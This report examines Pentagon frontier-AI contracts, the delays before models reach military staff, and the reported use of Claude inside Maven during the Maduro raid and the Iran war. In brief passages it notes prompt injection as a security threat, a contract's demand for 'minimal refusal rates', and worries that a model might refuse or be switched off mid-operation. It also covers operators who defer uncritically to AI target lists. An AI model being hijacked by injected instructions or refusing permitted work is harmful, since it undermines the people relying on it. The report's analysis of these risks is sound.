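The CDAO made four awards, the first to OpenAI on 16 June 2025. According to the War Department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), OpenAI would develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both warfighting and office work and finish by about July 2026. Anthropic, Google and xAI won awards on 14 July. The War Department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) describes all three awards in almost the same words and lists xAI as "AIQ Phase LLC".

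All four are other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon can use to develop prototypes. Officials write the terms of each one instead of using the standard federal conditions, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor. These four have prices fixed in advance, so the Pentagon does not reimburse the companies' actual costs. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often award a production contract without a new competition, so a small agreement can lead to a much larger one.

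The $200 million is the most the Pentagon can spend under each agreement, not the amount it has spent. When it made the awards, the CDAO obligated, or legally committed to pay, $1,999,998 to each company. That comes to about $8 million for the four companies, or 1 percent of the possible $800 million.

OpenAI's total rose by one dollar in the nine months to 31 March 2026, to $1,999,999, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page on a website that tracks federal contracts. The Pentagon had also extended the contract's end date by a year, to June 2027. HigherGov's records for Anthropic, Google and xAI date from August 2025, so they don't include any later commitments.

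Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted OpenAI's 13-month schedule with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which often run for many years and guarantee only a small percentage of the headline sum. Later figures make OpenAI's award look more typical. U.S. Cyber Command signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training" and committed its full maximum value of $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is 75 percent more than the Pentagon committed under the $200 million award.

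Large ceilings have become common in federal AI contracts. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that the money obligated under these contracts rose from $261 million to $675 million between 2022 and 2024, while their potential value rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion. The obligated share of potential value fell from about 74 percent to 15 percent.

The military may have used these companies' models more than the low obligations suggest, because public data may leave out classified spending and an office that uses Claude in Maven presumably pays Palantir rather than Anthropic. The data are also confusing. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as fully funded with a maximum value of about $2 million, while the Pentagon's notice gives $200 million. GAO concluded that better contracting data would help the Pentagon judge how well these agreements work.

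The four awards are therefore weaker evidence of a free-spending military than their headline value suggests. They also gave the companies little financial reason to hurry. Breaking Defense calculated that $200 million was 2 percent of the annual revenue OpenAI claimed at the time, and $2 million would be 0.02 percent.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The CDAO (2025) said the awards would help it develop workflows that rely on AI agents. One of its officials told Breaking Defense that the work would go beyond the language models the department already had. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support. When DefenseScoop asked for details, an official sent a statement about managing risk and declined to answer follow-up questions.

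More details came out after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to provide access to their best language models and to refine them for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. They also agreed to:

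- brief officials on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading
- comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI
- run training seminars and tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis or operation as a game
- forecast the risks of their own future models

In return, the Pentagon could share test data, briefings on threats and missions, and its plans for AI. A large part of the work was therefore advice, which a company can give without any staff officer using its model. The Pentagon later added items to the list, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

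The companies described what their awards might lead to. Google Cloud wrote that the department "may deploy" its technology. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported that xAI's plans included models for classified environments. Neither Google Cloud's statement nor xAI's reported plans included a date.

Staff also had other ways to get these models. When it announced the awards, the CDAO said it was already providing many of the latest models to combatant commands and the Joint Staff through Ask Sage, and to the wider department through Maven and other data platforms. Anthropic said its first federal deployments in national security had begun more than a year earlier.

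### Chatbots for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, made separate deals that summer. On 6 August GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. On 12 August it offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. It added Gemini for Government at a discount on 21 August and Grok for $0.42 per organization in late September.

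It is unclear how far these offers covered defense staff. The CDAO had said in July that it was working with GSA to bring AI to the federal government, but ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic OneGov Deal to Deliver Claude AI to All Government Branches* describes the Claude offer as covering the civilian executive branch, Congress and the courts. Even an eligible defense office would have needed an IL5-approved version to handle most CUI.

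Google's offer has the clearest connection to the military, because GenAI.mil opened with Gemini for Government 110 days later. But the Pentagon had its own contract with Google and hasn't said which agreement it used to buy the product. The dollar offers are better evidence that price was not an obstacle than that defense staff had access.

### Agreements for classified networks

Seven months after the July 2025 awards, Claude was still the only model from the four companies available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon could also have bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft. Anthropic then refused new terms for classified work because they lacked the limits it wanted, and the Pentagon turned to its competitors.

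On 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment to its 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. On 2 March, OpenAI published extra language that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this as another amendment to the existing contract.

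According to the documents The Intercept obtained, OpenAI's engineers can also work inside combatant commands and other military organizations to help install and use the system. The section on "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. OpenAI described its safeguards at length but did not say when staff could log in.

Google reached its own agreement in late April. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

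On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies. The Department of War lists eight, but Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) and the Washington Examiner leave out Oracle. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon added Oracle after reporters had written their first stories.

The announcement covers "lawful operational use" at IL6 and IL7 but gives no starting date, and the Pentagon did not publish the agreements. DefenseScoop (2026) could not determine whether all eight companies already had authorization for classified networks, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions.

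### From signature to first login

None of these agreements came with a public date for staff access, so the only way to measure the gap is to compare the signing dates with the arrival dates. A negative gap means that staff had access before the company signed.

| Company and agreement | Date | Where staff got the model | Access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 award | 14 July 2025 | Palantir, IL6 | 7 November 2024 | −249 days |
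| Anthropic, 2025 award | 14 July 2025 | GenAI.mil | Excluded | None |
| Google, 2025 award | 14 July 2025 | GenAI.mil | 9 December 2025 | 148 days |
| xAI, 2025 award | 14 July 2025 | GenAI.mil | 31 August 2026 | 413 days |
| OpenAI, 2025 award | 16 June 2025 | GenAI.mil | 31 August 2026 | 441 days |
| OpenAI, classified agreement | 27 February 2026 | Microsoft, top secret | 16 January 2025 | −407 days |
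| OpenAI, classified agreement | 27 February 2026 | Maven | By 10 September 2026 | At most 195 days |
| SpaceX (xAI), May 2026 list | 1 May 2026 | Maven | By 10 September 2026 | At most 132 days |

The last row is the weakest, because the Washington Examiner reported that the military was already using SpaceX's tools before May. For the other companies on the May list, including Google, no public source gives a start date for Pentagon use under the new agreements.

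Google, xAI and OpenAI won nearly identical awards within a month of each other, but their models reached GenAI.mil 148 to 441 days after the awards. The first company to win an award was one of the last two to have its models on the platform. The award date would therefore have been a poor basis for forecasting when a company's models would arrive. The gaps don't show that anyone missed a deadline, because the 2025 awards paid for prototypes and not for GenAI.mil.

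About 94 of the 148 days after Google's contract passed before anyone gave the order to build GenAI.mil, so engineers and security officials don't account for the whole wait.

OpenAI's classified agreement has both a negative and a positive gap because Microsoft's cloud and Maven were separate routes to the company's models. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

### What a contract can measure

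Contracts are good evidence of what officials wanted. The four 2025 awards show that the CDAO wanted several competing suppliers and was interested in agents while most staff had no approved chatbot. The rush to sign new classified agreements in early 2026 shows how urgently the Pentagon wanted alternatives to Claude.

Contracts also make it possible to count suppliers, with some care. The Pentagon called all eight companies on its May list "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were there at least partly because they run the cloud services that other companies' models need, so the list doesn't mean that officers have eight models to choose from.

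A signed contract is the best evidence of the terms of use, which matter most to outsiders, but the public versions can be unreliable. One document the Pentagon released called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" on national security work. A government lawyer confirmed it as the signed contract and then withdrew the confirmation, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected that language in a draft. The Pentagon promised the correct version but didn't say when it would provide it, and the matching passage in the February 27 agreement is blacked out.

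No contract made public so far gives the model version that staff received, the date they could first log in, or the number who did. But a signing date can set the earliest possible date for access through a particular route. For example, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI itself oversees on classified networks cannot have become available before 27 February 2026.

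## What causes the delays, and has policy shortened them?

The longest documented delays come from getting a company's service approved for the first time. Companies whose service already had approval have delivered some new models in zero to 35 days. In January 2026 the Pentagon set a limit of 30 days from public release, but of the four models released since then whose dates are known, only one clearly met it.

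### Approving the service

GPT-4's arrival in a top-secret cloud gives the best measure of how long approval takes by itself. Microsoft had the hardware in place and the model running there by 7 May 2024, and agencies got permission to use the service for top-secret work 254 days later. Some engineering probably continued during that time, so approval alone may have taken less time.

For military software in general, Courtney says the wait for an Authorization to Operate (ATO) is usually three to six months or longer. Cameron Stanley, who became the Pentagon's AI chief in January 2026, said it can take as long as two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. The figures are compatible because Courtney describes routine cases and Stanley describes the slowest ones. Both were arguing for a faster process. No frontier model with known dates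 has waited two years for approval, although a model that never got approval might not appear in the public record.

Stanley was concerned that models become outdated before they reach users. This happened to GPT-4, because OpenAI had released GPT-4o by the time GPT-4 received approval. The Pentagon hopes to save time by having generative AI write the compliance documents, which can run to many pages. That would help when paperwork causes the delay, but not when engineers have to fix a security flaw.

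### One office accepting another's approval

An approval in one part of the Pentagon often does not count in another. Courtney describes an Air Force model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. Each service decides for itself how large a test sample must be, which statistical methods are valid and which attacks a model must withstand. If each review took three to six months and the Navy started after the Air Force finished, the two would take six months to a year.

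GenAI.mil avoids much of this duplication because a single office runs it for every service. Duplication is worse for models that a service retrains on its own data. The Army and Navy label and store data differently, so engineers may have to convert it before retraining or testing a model from another service.

In a January memo, Hegseth told the CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer to arrange "rapid ATO reciprocity", in which one office accepts another's authorization. He offered this to "pace-pushing leaders", so it is unclear whether an ordinary command can demand it.

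### Chips and cleared staff

Moving a model to an isolated network requires transferring its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. I know of no published figure for how long the transfer alone takes. GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds in 35 days, so the transfer, installation and any checks together took no longer than that.

But Microsoft already had new chips in both clouds. A network without spare chips has to get them first, and new data centers take years to build. Steckler reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon's latest budget request included $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", which Congress had not yet approved. New models may take longest to reach computers in the field. OpenAI has said ChatGPT needs too much computing power and connectivity to suit combat, according to Nextgov.

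Staffing is another constraint, since secret clouds need engineers with security clearances to maintain them. Steckler reports that the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, along with much specialist knowledge. These losses could lengthen the queue for approvals, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### Agreeing on terms

The time needed to agree on terms varies the most. OpenAI signed its classified agreement within days of the breakdown between Anthropic and the Pentagon, while Anthropic never reached a deal for GenAI.mil. When the portal opened in December 2025, officials said it would soon include Claude, according to Vincent, but Claude was still missing when ChatGPT and Grok were added 265 days later.

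The January memo that requires faster delivery also made these negotiations harder. It directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon may have good reasons for these terms, but each supplier that refuses them leaves staff with fewer models, even if the remaining companies deliver quickly.

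### Seven months for ChatGPT Mil

ChatGPT Mil is the best-documented case of a new product going through security testing for GenAI.mil. Staff got access 203 days after OpenAI's announcement, slightly above the top of Courtney's usual range. Nextgov attributes the wait to "months of security testing".

Contracting, usage terms and cloud authorization probably explain little of that time. OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract since June 2025. When it announced the product in February 2026, it said its safeguards would support "all lawful uses", so OpenAI and the Pentagon had apparently settled the issue that kept Claude out. It also said the product would run in already authorized government cloud infrastructure.

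That leaves the product itself and its connection to the portal. DISA normally builds the environment around a model while the NSA looks for ways to break into it. If the NSA finds a security flaw, DISA presumably has to fix it before the NSA tests again, so the finishing date is hard to predict.

Repeated rounds of fixes might explain why the launch missed its early-July target by seven to nine weeks, but Nextgov gives no reason for the delay. DISA is still building while the NSA tests, so the time attributed to "security testing" probably includes a good deal of building. Nobody has said how the 203 days divide between the two.

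Grok's launch suggests another cause. In January, Hegseth said Grok would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month", according to Air University. It launched 212 days after the end of January, on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. The two companies are unlikely to have finished separate security reviews on the same day. More likely, both were waiting for something they shared, such as changes to the portal or a decision to launch them together. If so, part of each delay was unrelated to testing that company's model.

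### The 30-day rule

Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 says, under the heading "AI Model Parity", that delivery within 30 days "shall be a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

This gives the rule some force over new purchases but little over earlier ones, including the four agreements of 2025. Officials use a procurement criterion to choose between vendors, so a company that takes 60 days could still win if its model were better or its rivals slower. The memo names no penalty for a vendor that misses the limit. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it also left the question of how to comply to later guidance.

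The table compares the rule with the models whose dates are known.

| Model | Released | Where | Wait | Within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Microsoft, secret and top secret | 35 days | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | GenAI.mil | About 131 days | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | GenAI.mil | At most 67 days | Unclear, because some staff had a preview |
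| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | GenAI.mil | Probably 179 days | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | GenAI.mil | 0 days | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July 2026 | GenAI.mil | More than 53 days | No |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash came out before the memo, so they show what the waits were like without the rule. Of the four later models, one met the limit, two missed it and one is uncertain. The evidence for the one that met it is the word of two Google employees. No new Claude model reached GenAI.mil within the limit.

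Having an approved service seems to shorten delays more than the rule does. Google's waits got much shorter after January, as the rule intended, but Google already had an approved service, which ran on the same infrastructure as its commercial one. OpenAI, which had to get a new product onto the portal, took more than six months under the same rule. GPT-5.2 reached the classified clouds six days after Hegseth signed the memo, so Microsoft must have done most of the work before then. The rule may have given Google a reason to hurry, since the company wants to keep selling to the Pentagon.

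The memo doesn't tell the CDAO to publish its monthly "deployment velocity" figures. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its seven priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status. The second claim is too sweeping, because the Pentagon has publicized the launches and growing number of users of GenAI.mil, one of the seven. But user numbers don't show how quickly new models arrive.

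### The Barrier Removal Board

The January memo also called for a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and is overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive requirements not written into law and escalate other obstacles for a quick decision. Hegseth said the department would treat slow authorizations and testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

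The board could presumably waive a testing step that exists only in a department manual, but not the requirements Congress had just added by law. The defense authorization act signed on 18 December 2025 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for AI. According to Courtney, the policy must cover threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The act also required a team to set department-wide standards for testing models. Those standards add a check, but they could eventually save time if they lead one service to accept another's test results.

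Courtney mainly criticizes the board for handling problems one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He would prefer a standing certification that every service accepts by default. Waivers also can't produce chips or fix a security flaw that the NSA has found.

Hegseth said in January that he had already set up the team, so it should have been available throughout ChatGPT Mil's 203-day wait. Perhaps nobody asked it for help, or it couldn't remove the obstacles. The wait might also have been longer without it. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with clearing non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal", but think building up the people, policies and infrastructure to use AI widely is the harder task.

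### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the push for faster deployment to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry say it requires deployment within a month, but its public text gives no number of days. The 30-day limit comes from Hegseth's memo.

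NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their procurement procedures so that they could quickly bring in the best models from several vendors. The stated aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. The order does not require agencies to publish the revised procedures, so an agency could meet the deadline without any public record of it.

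Other parts of the memorandum address particular causes of delay:

- A plan to give the agencies enough computing power, including new high-security facilities, was due within 90 days, by 3 September.
- Shared exchanges for models and data, which staff could reach from separate secure networks, were to get under way within 120 days.
- Officials also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which could make it easier for one agency to trust another's results.

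The computing plan depends on Congress funding it. Kane and Chaudhry also object that the memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI without naming an office to ensure it or directing any funds to the work.

One provision could slow updates. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from a vendor that switches off or changes a model during a war, but replacing a model with its successor is surely a material change too. If officials approve each replacement separately, same-day updates become harder. A standing approval for updates that pass agreed tests would avoid the problem.

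Commentators disagree about which way policy is moving. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the same memorandum and in an executive order that Trump signed three days earlier. Small Wars Journal's reading seems more accurate on how quickly staff get models, since the memorandum calls for the best ones to be available "without delay" and orders faster procurement. But only about three of the memorandum's eleven deadlines concern buying, sharing or running AI. Most of the others cover rules, security, testing and training, which gives Klare's reading some support.

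The executive order could still shorten the delays. It asks developers to share certain new models with the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. For example, a 45-day security review would break the 30-day rule if it started on release day, but if it started 30 days earlier, it would end 15 days after release with no tests dropped. This would work only if the officials who approve military networks took part in the early testing or accepted its results. The order is meant to address national security and cybersecurity risks, not to get models ready for staff.

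### What testing is worth

Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernize its testing rather than gut it. He argues that when a military fields equipment before it is ready, either troops don't use it or it endangers them and their mission. Weak testing can therefore slow adoption even if it speeds delivery. His clearest software example is a warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis.

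His other examples are weapons. The Replicator program fielded the Switchblade drone quickly by Pentagon standards, but limited early testing had left it unprepared for electronic jamming in Ukraine. The THAAD missile defense system failed tests for years, and its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The program took 16 years to field anything, and haste may have lengthened it.

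Delays can be deadly too. Steckler recalls that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, troops urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. They waited years, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died. A careful process is worthwhile only if the flaws it catches would have done more harm than the wait.

Kane and Chaudhry apply the argument about trust to the 30-day rule, writing that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, its operators learn not to trust it and find ways around it. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 test on which frontier models gave made-up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, but those rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

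They also worry about the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people defer too readily to a machine's confident answers. In that case, poor testing would not slow adoption, and people would make more mistakes. GenAI.mil fits this second worry better. The Pentagon launched it in a hurry, which evidently did not deter its first million users, though that doesn't mean they trusted its answers the right amount.

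Stanley (2026) took a more confident view in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May. He said the campaign against Iran was proving the value of AI in combat, and that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million people. Combat is demanding, but it is a poor substitute for a test with known answers, because a commander can count the targets a system proposed but may take months to learn which were wrong.

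Much of this argument concerns a different kind of test from the ones that held up ChatGPT Mil. DISA and the NSA were mainly checking whether attackers could get in or data could get out, while Steckler and Kane and Chaudhry mostly want to know whether a system does its job reliably. The Pentagon could cut duplicate security reviews without losing any evidence about reliability. Instead, it has reduced its capacity to collect that evidence, ordering cuts in May 2025 of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its operational testing office and 80 percent to the budget. With fewer testers, the remaining tests may also take longer to start.

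The wait for Gemini 3.5 Flash was zero days, so either the government had tested the model before its release or staff began using it before anyone in government had tested it. Using an untested model is probably acceptable for travel forms and memos, because the person who asked for a draft can read it before sending it. Steckler would accept testing by users for cheap tools with narrow functions, but a frontier model isn't narrow, since the same model could fill out a travel form on GenAI.mil and help choose targets in Maven. A month of testing may be far too long for travel forms and too short for choosing targets.

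## When did frontier models enter military operations?

The first named operation in which a military reportedly used a frontier model was the American raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. There is much better evidence that the United States used one in its war with Iran, which began eight weeks later. Both cases involve Claude, but nobody has disclosed which version the military used, so the time from the model's release to its use in an operation could be anywhere from a few weeks to nearly two years.

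### The Maduro raid

In February 2026, two people with knowledge of the matter said the military had used Claude during the Maduro raid, not just in preparing for it, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Neither newsroom could establish what Claude did, and Axios could not confirm that Palantir was involved.

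The closest thing to official confirmation came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes Michael saying on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether the operation had used its AI. Michael began to worry about what would happen if the software failed or refused a request in "the next fight like this one". He would have had little reason to worry about this unless the Pentagon had relied on Claude in the raid, but he does not say so in the quoted remarks. He was also defending the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the dependence sound alarming.

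Anthropic declined to comment on whether the raid had used Claude. It denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Whether Anthropic asked if Claude had been used is disputed, but even if it did, that would be little evidence that the raid used Claude, since the company presumably asked because it didn't know.

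The evidence for the raid is grade C because it rests on unnamed sources. Published accounts can also get the date wrong. Scientific American gives 3 January, but CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts Maduro's capture in February, when the news about Claude came out. Measuring the lag to the Axios article instead of the raid would add 41 days.

The military was probably using models for mission work before this. Axios reported that it had already used Claude to analyze satellite imagery and intelligence. By June 2025, agencies could also use GPT-4o and Claude Gov on classified networks. No public account of this work names an operation, so none of it counts here as a model's first mission use.

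### Claude in the war with Iran

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The day before, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the Pentagon had six months to phase them out. Early reports that CENTCOM was still using Claude did not explain how, and the Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, could only infer that it was doing so through Maven.

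By 6 March, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026) had relayed a Washington Post report that the military used Maven, with Claude inside it, in striking 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who first reported that GPT-4 was in the top-secret cloud, said in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that her own reporting also identified Maven and Claude.

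Officials confirmed less than this. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said in a video on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He named no system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters that month that the company's products "are integrated with Anthropic", according to CSIS. It is therefore confirmed on the record that CENTCOM used AI in the war and that Palantir's software used Claude, but only unnamed sources link the two. The link is another grade C, though several newsrooms reported it and the evidence is far stronger than for the raid.

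Anthropic is a poor source on when its models entered military operations. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the government on 9 March, says only that the Pentagon was "reportedly" using Claude in its most important missions. Manson told Hendrix that no supplier can see everything the military does with the supplier's tools on a classified network.

### What Claude did inside Maven

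Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Post's report that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to CPO Magazine, Michael has described a much more limited role, in which Claude summarized information for analysts and helped plan logistics.

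Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) raises the strongest doubt, calling Claude an add-on that Maven could do without. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing strike damage are older than any large language model. Shashank Joshi of The Economist, cited in the article, says Claude helps Maven's other parts work together but does not recommend targets directly.

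These accounts are consistent if Claude worked mainly on what other software had found. Suppose an image-recognition model marks 400 vehicles in satellite pictures. A planner asks for the likely missile launchers near a road, most urgent first, and the language model turns the request into a search and then a ranked list. The planner would probably call that list a recommendation, even though another program had found every vehicle on it. Manson similarly says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding the targets.

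### From fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000

The most quoted evidence of Claude's effect is a set of figures that Steckler attributes to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery and maps. According to these figures, computer vision, the software that recognizes objects in images, raised the pace from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

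The claim originates in Manson's book, *Project Maven*. CSIS reports it as a fivefold increase in targeting speed from language models, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision, and says that the official is anonymous. GZERO Media (2026) repeats the numbers, citing Manson. All three accounts rely on one unnamed official, whose agency was responsible for Maven's computer vision at the time.

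None of these versions defines a processed target. GZERO Media's wording is that the system "could process" that many a day, which describes capacity and not strikes. The term probably means a possible target that staff have located, identified and prepared for someone to decide on. Defense One lists the steps that surround such a decision:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike.
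3. A specialist matches targets with weapons.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff send orders to the units.

The 5,000 figure doesn't show how many of these steps each target had passed. A CENTCOM spokesperson told Manson that AI tools help generate "points of interest", a looser term than "target", so some of the 5,000 may be candidates that people later rejected.

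American forces struck far fewer targets. The table uses Cooper's count for the first day and two CENTCOM fact sheets for the longer periods.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 13 days | About 6,000 | About 460 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

At 5,000 a day, the military could have processed 190,000 targets in 38 days, almost fifteen times as many as it struck. Even on the busiest day, it made no more strikes than computer vision supposedly allowed without Claude. The supply of aircraft and munitions, or of targets worth hitting, probably limited strikes more than processing speed did.

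Speed matters most for dynamic targets, which forces find or track in real time. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted 4,000 of these, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is about 105 a day. Staff could have prepared many of the other 9,000 before the war began.

The starting figure of fewer than 100 is also doubtful as a measure of what the military could do without AI. Cooper described the Iran campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If he meant targets per day, American forces hit about 500 a day in 2003, fourteen years before Maven existed. CSIS calls the 1,000 strikes of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System, but it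 seems to treat a processing rate as a limit on strikes. The official may have been describing a single headquarters or a fixed number of staff.

### Speed, accuracy and success

If 20 people each work a 12-hour day checking targets, they can spend almost two and a half hours of staff time on each one at 100 targets a day, but less than three minutes at 5,000. If the share of bad targets stays the same, fifty times as many get through, and that share could easily rise. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a skeptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea of why the software had flagged each target.

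On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change.

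Defense One infers that Maven let the process run faster than people could check it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who told The New York Times that human error was to blame and new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Klare considers it unclear whether AI played a role. No public evidence ties the mistake to Claude, and an outdated record could have led to the same strike without AI. Still, a faster process gives staff less time to notice that a record is out of date.

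Outsiders can't judge accuracy without knowing how many proposed targets were wrong and how many of those the reviewers caught. That evidence is secret, and Sullivan notes that even the military often can't establish what was on the ground. He adds that more targets can mean more civilian deaths even if every target is lawful, because legal limits on expected civilian harm apply to each strike, not to the whole campaign.

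The number of targets also doesn't measure success. According to the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), Caine said the force had achieved its three objectives of destroying Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defense industry. Ten days into the war, he reported that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. Those percentages are better evidence of success than a target count, but they reflect everything the Americans and Israelis did, and nobody seems to have estimated AI's share. In April, Manson said the United States had not yet achieved its war aims. She also said the 1,000 strikes on the first day were not necessarily due to AI.

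### Cyber Command and the NSA

Little is public about the use of frontier models in cyber operations. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command was piloting commercial models and building systems that let operators switch between vendors. He did not name any operations, and he ruled out letting a tool run without human control.

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by 19 April 2026, according to two sources cited by Axios that day. Axios could not learn how the agency was using the model, but said other organizations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The Financial Times later reported that the agency had begun exploring offensive uses, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which adds that it is unclear whether any live operation has used the model.

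### How old could the models have been?

The lag is shortest if the military had Anthropic's newest public model on the day of the operation. For the raid, that was Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. For the Iran war, it was either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which Anthropic's complaint dates to February 2026.

The lag is longest if Palantir was still running the oldest Claude models it had offered on classified networks, the Claude 3 family, released on 4 March 2024.

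| Operation | Shortest mission lag | Longest mission lag | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro raid, 3 January 2026 | 40 days | 670 days | C |
| Iran war, from 28 February 2026 | Less than four weeks | 726 days | C |

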